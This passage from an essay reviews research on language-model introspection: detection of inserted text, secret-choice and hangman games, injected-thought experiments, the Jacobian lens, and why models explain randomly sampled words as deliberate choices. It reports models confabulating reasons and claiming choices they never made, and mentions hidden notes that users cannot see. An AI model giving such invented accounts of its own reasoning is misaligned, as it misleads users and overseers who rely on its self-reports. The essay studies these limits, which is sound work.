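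The results were very different for what the models went on to write. They often returned to their usual preference, sometimes with an "actually" and sometimes without comment. When the inserted opinion was contrary to the model's own, the odds that the model ended up favouring a different answer from the inserted one rose at least 6.5-fold in every model and 32-fold in Opus 4.5. Foreign style had little or no consistent effect on these odds. In 28% of cases where the inserted answer was complete, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without disowning the text. Inserted text, like Llama's surprise signal, can change a model's behaviour without the model reporting it.

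The influence of style has two possible explanations. Models may recognise foreign writing from the text, as an outsider who knew their style could, or they may notice that many of its words were slightly unexpected. When Asvin G. and Lindsey tested five models on their own and each other's replies, each model predicted the next token with the lowest entropy when it read its own. A reworded passage may therefore contain a small mismatch at almost every word, while a contrary opinion may depend on a single word such as "coffee". Wang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results fit either explanation.

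When Opus 4.5 could reason first, it mentioned an unfamiliar voice as evidence in 77% of its explanations for insertions at the start of an answer. For inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, usually a visible reasoning marker that Opus 4.5 rarely produces in reply to casual questions. That marker may account for much of the 35% detection rate for inserted reasoning. Because the model produced these explanations, they are weaker evidence than the effects of rewording.

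In another test, models judged whether they had written long transcripts of programming work. Some, notably Gemini models and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a transcript if the work had succeeded. Success is evidence of authorship only if the model succeeds more often than the others, so these answers seem to confuse who wrote the work with who deserves credit for it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias and answered "not me" to almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

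## Reported choices that were never made before the question

A user can also ask about something that never appeared in the text, such as a number the model was supposed to pick in secret. The model will usually name a number, and the user will assume it picked that number earlier, but often it had not picked one before answering.

### The secret number

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". After a few questions, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers "7". This answer can't be a report of an earlier choice, for the following reasons:

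1. After "DONE", the context contains only the instructions and that one word, so it is the same in every run of the game.
2. The model's state after "DONE" is therefore also the same in every run, apart from rounding.
3. Suppose the user always asks the same questions and the software uses greedy decoding until the reveal. The runs then stay identical up to the last answer.
4. The software samples the last answer at a temperature above zero. One run produces "7" and another "3".
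5. If both answers reported earlier choices, the two runs would have had to differ before the reveal. They didn't, so the random draw made the difference.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. The term also covers the reasons a model gives for such a choice.

The argument doesn't depend on greedy decoding. If the software samples every answer, "Is it above 5?" may get a yes in one run and a no in another, and later positions can attend to whichever answer was sampled. But in each run the model narrows down the number by answering, rather than reporting a number it already had.

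Greedy decoding doesn't show that the model chose the number before the question either. The model would give the same number every time, but the question adds tokens to the context, so the answer comes from a new state, and the number may have become the most likely one only then.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, made the same point with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot asked to do the same makes up each answer so that it fits the earlier ones. The paper describes all the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition", with each answer ruling some of them out. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a version of the game for teaching students about language models, compares this to a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler,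 in which nobody picks an object at the start and one emerges from the answers.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest a test in which the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the model's reply. Sometimes the model will name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. They argue that this couldn't happen if the model had thought of an object at the start.

That is slightly too strong, because a model could hold one object in its activations and the draw could still select the name of another, just as it selected "water" when "tea" was more probable. How often the object changes is therefore relevant evidence. A model that names the same object every time hasn't necessarily chosen it in advance either, since it may just give that name a very high probability.

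### The same game with a choice in the context

Shkolnikov tested the argument on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models saw ten numbered options and had to choose one secretly. The experimenter wrote the "DONE" and the answers to five yes-or-no questions in advance, then measured how probable each option was when the model had to say which one it had chosen. In another version, the system prompt told the model that its secret choice was option 8.

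The models spread their answers across the ten options when they had no assigned choice, but gave an assigned choice about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the number listed under the assigned option, they were right in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also had the software sample a choice and add it to the conversation, and the models' later answers matched it about 99% of the time. So these models can reliably keep to a choice once the context contains one.

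The model's stated reasons followed the same pattern. When the system prompt said that the model had chosen option 8 because it was even-numbered, the model later gave that reason. Otherwise, it justified whichever option had come up.

These results cast doubt on an earlier study. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or one of ten things. After each question in the game, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy what it had picked, and treated the reply as the model's internal belief. GPT-4o's reply changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things, even at temperature 0. The researchers concluded that models fail to hold on to unstated goals.

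Shkolnikov found similar changes when the models had no assigned choice, and almost none when they had one. If there was no choice to begin with, the changes can't show that the model forgot or replaced one. Some of the changes may be sensible, because every yes or no answer rules out options that were possible before.

Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its replies close to the first one. The replies then changed in 14% of turns instead of 37%, but another model still found contradictions in every game it checked. The training made the reported choice more stable but did not make the model's other answers agree with it.

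### Hangman and private memory

In hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model with access only to the visible conversation cannot reliably play the first role. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the other player guesses A. The correct reply is yes if the secret word is "planet" and no if it is "jungle". The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes in each and can't reliably be right in both.

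The proof applies only to a model that can play with any word. A model that used "planet" in every game could answer every guess correctly from the conversation alone, and a new opponent wouldn't notice. The proof rules out only secrets that vary between games with the same visible conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fitted the board, one candidate per copy. The revealed word was among the five. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

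The tests used two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games per combination. The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models.

| What the model could read | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and what a commercial-style memory system retrieved | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
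| The conversation and short private notes | 76–100% | 18–96% |

In the best version of the private notes, the software called the model again after each reply to rewrite the notes, then inserted them into the next prompt. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed for all the reasoning. The memory systems in the second row did poorly because they stored only what had come up in the conversation, such as the letters guessed, so they did not store the secret word.

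When the model had to decide whether to update its private notes, hangman scores fell to between 12% and 78%. Qwen3-32B passed at most 20% of the diagnosis games with any method, and without notes it often failed by revealing the illness.

Notes and written reasoning work because they record the result of a random draw as text. If a model writes "I'll take planet" where the user can't see it, later positions can read that word. Two runs can then have the same visible conversation but different secret words. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that a hidden monologue, or an encoded note in the visible conversation, would solve the problem.

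A choice made in a model's reasoning lasts only as long as that text stays in the context. Baldelli and colleagues played hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". When they guessed A, it replied that there was none, and the word in its reasoning was now "JUNGLE". The model had made a choice and then lost it, presumably because the software had removed the earlier reasoning. Newer models that keep their reasoning by default would probably have remembered the word.

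### Why consistent answers prove little

A model could in principle play a guessing game perfectly without storing a secret. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 10 and the user asks whether it is above 7. Three of the ten numbers are, so a model that improvises perfectly says yes with probability 0.3. After a yes, it reveals 8, 9 or 10 with equal probability, so each has an overall probability of 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. After a no, it reveals one of the other seven with equal probability, so each of those has an overall probability of 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. A player who had picked a number at random beforehand would produce the same games with the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from finished games whether the number was picked before the question.

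*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a program generates text token by token and passes k bits of hidden information from one step to the next, a program without hidden information can closely imitate it but has to be roughly 2^k times larger. A secret number from 1 to 10 takes fewer than four bits, so a program that improvises its answers would only have to be about ten times larger. For a 40-bit secret, it would have to be about a trillion times larger. Consistent answers are therefore good evidence of a stored secret only if improvising them would be too difficult.

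This also limits a test in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was one particular number, starting a fresh conversation for each question. A player with one secret number says yes only to that number, so the probabilities of a yes should add up to 1 across the ten numbers. For most of the 17 models the total was close to 0, because they nearly always answered no. The yes answers were most often to 7.

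A version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for numbers from 1 to 10, which looks like a pass. But its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the 1.09 was probably a coincidence. The perfect improviser would also pass, since it would say yes to each of the ten numbers with a probability of 0.1. Passing this test therefore isn't evidence for a stored number, though failing it is evidence against one.

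Contradictions are also weak evidence that a model hadn't chosen an object. In another game from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o had to compare a secret object with others by size, weight and similar properties, and it contradicted itself within 250 questions in 86.5% of games. When they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so most of these failures evidently didn't depend on whether the model had an object.

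Another test used a magic trick in which the user has the model think of four numbers, then shuffle and discard them according to instructions. If the model follows the steps, the last number left always matches one it set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 got this right in all 150 trials. However, its earlier replies, such as "I've got 4 numbers", were scripted. The model apparently picked its numbers only in the reasoning it wrote after the last instruction, when it could work through the whole trick at once.

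### Favourites and plans

The argument about "DONE" rules out a secret choice that differs between identical runs, but not a preference that all the runs share. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied how models respond when a user openly asks for a number between 1 and 30. Among the valid answers, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, while the larger Qwen3-8B gave 15 a probability of 0.53 and 17 a probability of 0.47.

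If Qwen3-4B had a similar preference after "DONE", the answer "I chose 17" would be partly right, because the state already favoured 17. But the state would have favoured 17 just as much in runs that ended with another number, such as 23, so "I chose 23" would misdescribe it.

The word a model reveals most often may also have had no influence on its earlier answers. When asked to reveal its word in hangman, GPT-OSS-120B named "planet" most often, but it passed only 12% of the games when it had access to just the visible conversation.

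Models can also have a real target word before they write it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if the network's representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They gave Qwen3 models incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" if it is going to write "accountant".

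In the 14-billion-parameter model, features representing "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Removing features of this kind made "an" less likely in sentences that needed it. Making such features five times stronger raised the probability of "an" in sentences where a model had wrongly preferred "a". If a user asked this model why it wrote "an", the answer "because I was going to write 'accountant'" could be correct.

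Planning further ahead seems to depend on the model. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem after a line ending in "grab it". It represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to the word. The Qwen3 models often represented a rhyme in advance but showed little sign of fitting the rest of the line to it. The argument about "DONE" still applies even when a model has a real plan, because runs with the same context would have the same plan.

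### How to find a stored target

Even if a classifier can predict the later answer from activations before the question, the model may not have stored that answer as a target. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. For some models, a classifier could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decision had been stored there, the models should have switched to the other animal, but they did so in fewer than 10% of cases. The classifier had probably used information about which animal was likely, although part of a decision could also have been stored at other positions.

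Huang and Liu found stronger evidence by changing the model's internal state. In one Qwen3-4B conversation, they increased a single activation just before the answer, which changed the answer from 17 to 15. The model writes these numbers one digit at a time, and both begin with "1". They stopped the intervention before the model processed that digit, so the text up to that point was the same in both cases, and the difference in the second digit must have come from the cached keys and values. Replacing the output of one attention head while the model processed the "1" was enough to restore 17.

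This shows that a state can retain a preference between two numbers after a token that fits both. However, the researchers selected this conversation because the answer changed. On a new prompt, the same kind of intervention shifted the probabilities but left the answer at 17. The experiment also doesn't show how the model came to prefer 17.

A similar test could check whether the activations after "DONE" hold a secret number. An experimenter would shift those activations towards 3 without changing the text, then ask both "Is it above 5?" and "Which number did you choose?" If the activations held a secret number, both answers should change to fit 3. If only the second answer changed, the intervention would merely have made the model more likely to name 3 when asked for a number.

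## Which readable internal states a model can put into words

Even when a model's activations hold information that later positions can read, the model may describe something else. Addition is a convenient example because most people know the method taught at school.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. They found two paths that run side by side:

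- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets a sum near 92.
- The other path finds only the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a sum ending in 5, much as a person would from a memorised table.

Of all the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together give the right answer.

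When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had used the school method, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers also traced the calculation in this conversation and found the same two paths. The explanation is partly right, since the network did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but neither path carries a 1 or adds the tens digits separately.

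Llama 3.1 8B also uses an unfamiliar method to add numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module that works with circular representations of numbers. On a circle of ten digits, for example, moving six steps forward from 9 leads to 5.

Claude's network computes much of the sum before its last layer, so later positions should be able to read at least some of the steps. Claude could explain the sum without them, because the numbers were in the context and the school method is common in the training text. The Anthropic researchers think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations, and separately developed circuits for adding because they produced correct answers. Neither process requires the explanation to match the circuits.

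One exchange can't show how often such mismatches occur. To measure that, researchers need to know which state the model should report, and the easiest way to know is to insert it themselves.

### Noticing an injected thought

In the best-known experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly.

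With the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" from these models was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects a fifth of the injections, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

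The explanation at the start of the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, it said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% without. Only two of its replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that successful reports may include made-up details. When a model calls an injected thought "overly intense", the experiment confirms that the thought was present but not that it was intense.

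Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model answered, so the model may have responded to a present disturbance rather than an earlier one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled this out by injecting the concept only while building the cache for the first turn. When the prompt contained the document with janus's argument, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. When the prompt lacked the document, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%. The injected state was in the cache in both cases, but the model hardly ever reported it without the document.

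The logit lens showed that the model's report of an injection was lost in the last two or three layers. The probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, none of which they tested: training on human feedback may have penalised unusual claims, the training text may rarely show an AI with this ability, or the model may answer "no" to any unfamiliar question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) finds that a model also needs enough layers after an injection to process it before its effect fades.

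### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

A strong disturbance could make a model less certain of everything, turning some confident "no" answers into "yes" regardless of the question. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss this objection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They report that Godet found this shift in Mistral-22B, and that it was about as large for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance when the task didn't call for a yes-or-no answer.

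In the Claude models, injection did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no". Lindsey also considered whether injection might make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and so lead it to claim a detection as the easiest way to bring the concept up. Another version of the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

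The objection is harder to rule out in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, where uncertainty probably explains some of the effect. On the control questions, injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points when the answer was obvious, by up to 8 points on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On the question about injection, the probability moved by 39.1 points in the most favourable case, but in several other conditions it moved less than on the questions people often get wrong.

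Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls closer to the original question. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and kept the story about a researcher who injects thoughts, but changed the question. When asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought, the models output "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves, for injections at many layers.

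Even at the layers where the models said yes more often about themselves, the injections led them to make some strange claims. With one setting, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at these layers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real. However, testing only obvious questions, like whether 1+1=3, would have missed much of the bias toward saying yes.

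Singh and colleagues raise a harder objection, that in Lindsey's experiment "someone changed my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true in exactly the same trials. A correct answer therefore can't show which of them the model detected. They added trials with no injection, where the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when the models could also answer that the prompt had influenced them, they failed to distinguish prompting from injection.

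Visible oddness alone doesn't always cause a false report, though. In another of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model's reply to the instructions was an unexplained "Bread" instead of "Ok". Neither of their models reported an injection when there was none. Since they used different models from Singh and colleagues, it's hard to know how general either result is.

I therefore take these reports as evidence that some models can detect an unusual internal state, but not that they can tell what made it unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the same limit. Their model detected the injections about as well when they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they gave it the true description.

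### Knowing that, without knowing what

A model that detects an injection may still fail to identify the injected concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14% correctly.

Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with little connection to the injected concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, and it was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. A model that partly recognised the concept might have said "sea" when the injected concept was "oceans". Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, so it may have fallen back on a typical word.

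Correct concepts also appeared later in the reply, typically after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong ones. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected almost as many injections but mentioned the correct concept much less often, especially with injections in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is wrong and then guesses the concept. On this account, it often guesses right only because the continuing injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

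This seems to conflict with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, in which a model picked many injected concepts from a list after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. A lingering bias towards a concept could lead the model to select the right item even if nothing in the network represents the concept as an injected thought. The same problem applies to Lindsey's example of a model that says "love" only because someone stimulated the right neurons.

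### How the network gives up its "no"

Macar and colleagues traced detection through Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They usually injected the concept at layer 37 and found two groups of features that produce the answer:

1. Features in the next few layers respond to the injection. Each is sensitive to particular directions and becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", and no small group of them matters much.
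2. Together, they suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61, which normally promote the answer "no". When the gates are quiet enough, the model can report an injection.

To test this, the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity while the injection continued, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then copied the gates' reduced activity into runs without an injection, and the model claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25% of the time. The model's report depends on the gates' activity, whether or not an injection caused it.

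Suppressing the features that most directly promoted "yes" made no real difference, which is evidence against the idea that injections simply push the model towards "yes". For 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concept vectors caused a detection, and so did its exact opposite. This could not happen if all detectable concepts shared one direction that pushes the model towards "yes".

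When the researchers made the model begin its reply by claiming a detection, returning the gates to normal reduced its ability to name the concept much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. So the network seems to use mostly different mechanisms to detect an injection and to name the concept, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from the replies.

The ability to detect injections depends on the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed a detection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Training the model to imitate good answers didn't produce the ability, which first appeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. No particular subject in the training data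 was necessary.

The same kind of training also suppresses reports. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% with a weaker injection, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The trained model therefore says "no" too readily for that answer to be informative, as the untrained model did with "yes".

Nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary training, so the circuit presumably developed for some other purpose. Lindsey suspects that models have several narrow circuits rather than one general ability to inspect themselves. This circuit responds to strong disturbances, and there is no reason to think an ordinary preference for tea over water would activate it.

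### Ordinary states, and the few that words can reach

Ordinary states are harder to study because a model can often guess them from the text. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models saw sentences labelled according to the models' own activations along some direction, then labelled new sentences fairly well. But when Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. Singh and colleagues then used an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. The models could not learn from examples to report their activations along that direction, even though the activations were present.

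In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of which ordinary states a model can report, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It mostly uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens treats all layers as if they represented words in the same way. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the last layer, at the same position and at later ones:

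J(layer) = average of ∂(last-layer stream at t′) ÷ ∂(stream at t in this layer), over 1,000 texts and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

This average is a matrix, a table of numbers that converts the stream at one layer into its typical contribution to the last layer. Applying the scoring step to the result gives a ranked list of words the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because a state can lead to a word in one context without generally making the model able to say it.

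The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is the set of states that a few of these directions can combine to form. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside it.

To test whether the small J-space part matters for reports, researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When it was about to say "soccer", they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and it said "rugby". They then repeated the experiment with full concept vectors, splitting each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Because the inside part made up only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variation, they scaled both parts to equal strength.

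| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |
| The part outside it, with the relevant J-space directions held fixed | 0% |

The part outside the J-space had almost no effect on the report, and the small effect it did have came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

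The model could also report J-space content from an earlier turn. The researchers injected a single direction, such as "lightning", into the user's message and made the model begin its reply by claiming that it had detected a thought. The model named the injected concept in most trials, and "lightning" did not appear in the rest of its reply. A small set of attention heads seems to carry this content between positions. Removing 1% of the heads in the relevant layers reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

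Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which looks like another default guess, similar to Qwen's "apple". The lens also showed "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's message, before the model had answered. So an answer that sounds invented can match something the network already represented, though the match doesn't make it an injected thought.

### What the model uses without being able to say it

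A state outside the J-space can still affect what a model writes. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and then did one of several tasks, while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's token positions.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
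| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches to another language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently didn't need "Spanish" in its J-space to write Spanish. It also detected the French sentence even though "French" had replaced "Spanish" there. This fits the evidence from injections that a model can detect something out of place without using the information it would need to name it.

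A counting task more clearly separated what the model uses from what it can report. When the model continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and changing the J-space directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer. The network used the line length in both cases, but the length was in a reportable form only when the task asked for it.

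This also suggests why Claude's account of addition went wrong. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the layers progressed. Each of these results can be written as a single token, but "a sum somewhere near 92" cannot, and the path that produces it may lie entirely outside the J-space. This is only a guess, because nobody has applied the lens to the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

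The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, so the model may still be able to put into words a state that the lens doesn't show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-space as an approximation of the set of reportable states.

Chat training changes the J-space so that the lens shows the assistant's reactions to a message while the model is still reading it. When someone prefills a reply that goes against the model's preferences, the lens shows the word "BUT". This signal would be a natural source for a later "I didn't mean to say that", since it is already close to words. It might also be why models so often return to their usual opinion after someone inserts a different one. However, "BUT" expresses disagreement, and a model can disagree with a word the sampler selected as well as one a developer typed, so the signal doesn't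 show where the word came from.

### What this leaves for the question about "water"

At the position before "water", the network favoured tea, and this preference is one of the states a model is more likely to report accurately. In the experiment with sports and other categories, the lens just before the model replied usually ranked the possible answers in nearly the same order as the next-token distribution. So "tea" was probably near the top of the J-space, perhaps along with other drinks. If the user asks "Which drink did you nearly say?", later positions could read this information and put it into words.

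Later positions may not have many layers in which to read and use the order of the drinks. The J-space has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, and the layers after that mostly prepare the next token. The order would be clearest towards the end of this range, where a later position that reads it has the fewest layers left. Also, the reports from earlier turns all involved injected concepts. Nobody has yet shown that a model can use its stored activations to name the runner-up to a word it wrote several turns ago.

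The model would find it harder to say why the network favoured tea. The reasons may include how often "drink" and "tea" occur together in its training text, or some feature of the system prompt that made hot drinks more likely. If automatic processing combined these influences, the model could report the result without having access to how it came about, as with 95.

Even if "healthy" was in the J-space before "water" and the model could report it, it might not have been a reason the model wrote "water". In the experiment with the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but it affected the answers in only some of them.

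The user's question also comes after the model has processed the tokens it asks about. In another experiment, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. When asked which word would come next, it correctly predicted an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. The question determined which properties, among those the network was using, became available in words.

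When a user asks "Why did you say that?" after a model has produced the word "water", the activations at earlier positions can no longer change. Later positions have to work out anew anything the network did not represent in a reportable form when it produced the word. If the question had come first, the network might have stored something different for later positions to read.

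## Why explanations describe sampled tokens as deliberate choices

When the user asks "Why did you say that?", the model may output "I wanted something simple." This answer describes a decision, but the network gave "tea" a higher probability than "water", and a random draw selected "water". A model can produce such an answer without having found any decision in its stored activations.

### An explanation is newly sampled text

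The network writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting the next token from the context. The context now includes "water", so the most likely explanations are those that fit it. If sampling had selected "coffee", the same model, with the same probabilities favoring tea, would have explained coffee instead, perhaps by saying that most people like it.

Random draws also shape the explanation. Once the reply begins "I chose water because", any common reason for drinking water can complete the sentence. Suppose the user regenerates the explanation several times and gets "it's healthy", "it's simple" and "everyone can drink it". The same text and the same stored activations precede all three, so the difference between them comes from the draws in the explanation, not from how the word "water" was produced. Each reason may have contributed to the choice of "water", but a user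 who sees only one reply will take its reason for the full explanation.

In Shkolnikov's experiment with secret choices, the models justified whichever option sampling had selected. This comes close to a direct test, but the models had to answer in one sentence beginning "I chose index N because", which left no room for "no particular reason" or for any mention of sampling. The result shows how readily models give a reason when the format requires one, but not how often they would do so if they could answer freely.

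A reason that comes before the choice, unlike one that comes after, can affect the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared three ways of asking open models about affordable housing: for a choice alone, for a choice followed by a reason, and for a reason followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one the model made when it gave no reason.

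| Model | Reason after the choice | Reason before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma | 1.4% | 35.3% |

A reason written afterwards can't have caused the choice, so the middle column shows how much the answers vary from other causes, such as the changed instructions. For Phi, these other causes account for most of the difference. For Qwen and Gemma, writing the reason first changed far more choices, although the experiment can't show that the content of the reasons caused those changes.

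A model that writes "I'll go for the simplest drink" in its reasoning before it answers could later say truthfully that it wanted something simple. But random sampling may have selected the word "simplest". The cause of its choosing that drink over another would then be a random draw in the hidden reasoning, which the user can't see.

### Two explanations of "water"

An accurate explanation of the word would be "It had a 5% chance and was sampled." The model is much less likely to write this than "I wanted something simple", and it has less evidence for part of the accurate explanation.

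| | "I wanted something simple" | "It had a 5% chance and the draw selected it" |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sentences in human writing | Very common | Rare outside texts about language models |
| Support in the conversation | Water is a simple drink | None beyond the word itself |
| Support in the stored activations | Possibly an association between water and simplicity | A leaning towards tea, but neither the 5% nor the draw |
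| Support from general knowledge | People often prefer simple answers | Chatbots usually sample their words |

The model has good general grounds for stating that a random draw selected the word, but it can't access the 5% figure. If it gave that number, it would be guessing, and the most accurate sentence in the table would be partly a confabulation that happened to be right. A model that used everything it can access might output, "I was probably leaning towards tea, and chatbots usually pick their words partly at random."

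The explanation "I wanted something simple" would also have fit if the model had answered "tea." A reason that fits all the likely answers equally well can't explain why one appeared instead of another, but it is still just as natural to write and read.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that training favours lovely explanations because people find them compelling. He tested models on two technical tasks. When the real causes were hard to observe, the models' success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate at which their explanations were correct. When the causes were easier to observe, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so coherence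 didn't indicate whether they were correct. Two tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, but the random draw that selects each token is an extreme case of a cause that the model can't observe.

### Explanations learned from human authors

When people explain in writing why they used a word, they usually give a purpose, and they have no sampler to mention. These explanations may be unreliable too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour by what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing what did. A model that imitated human explanations perfectly would therefore copy accounts that may have been wrong about the people who gave them.

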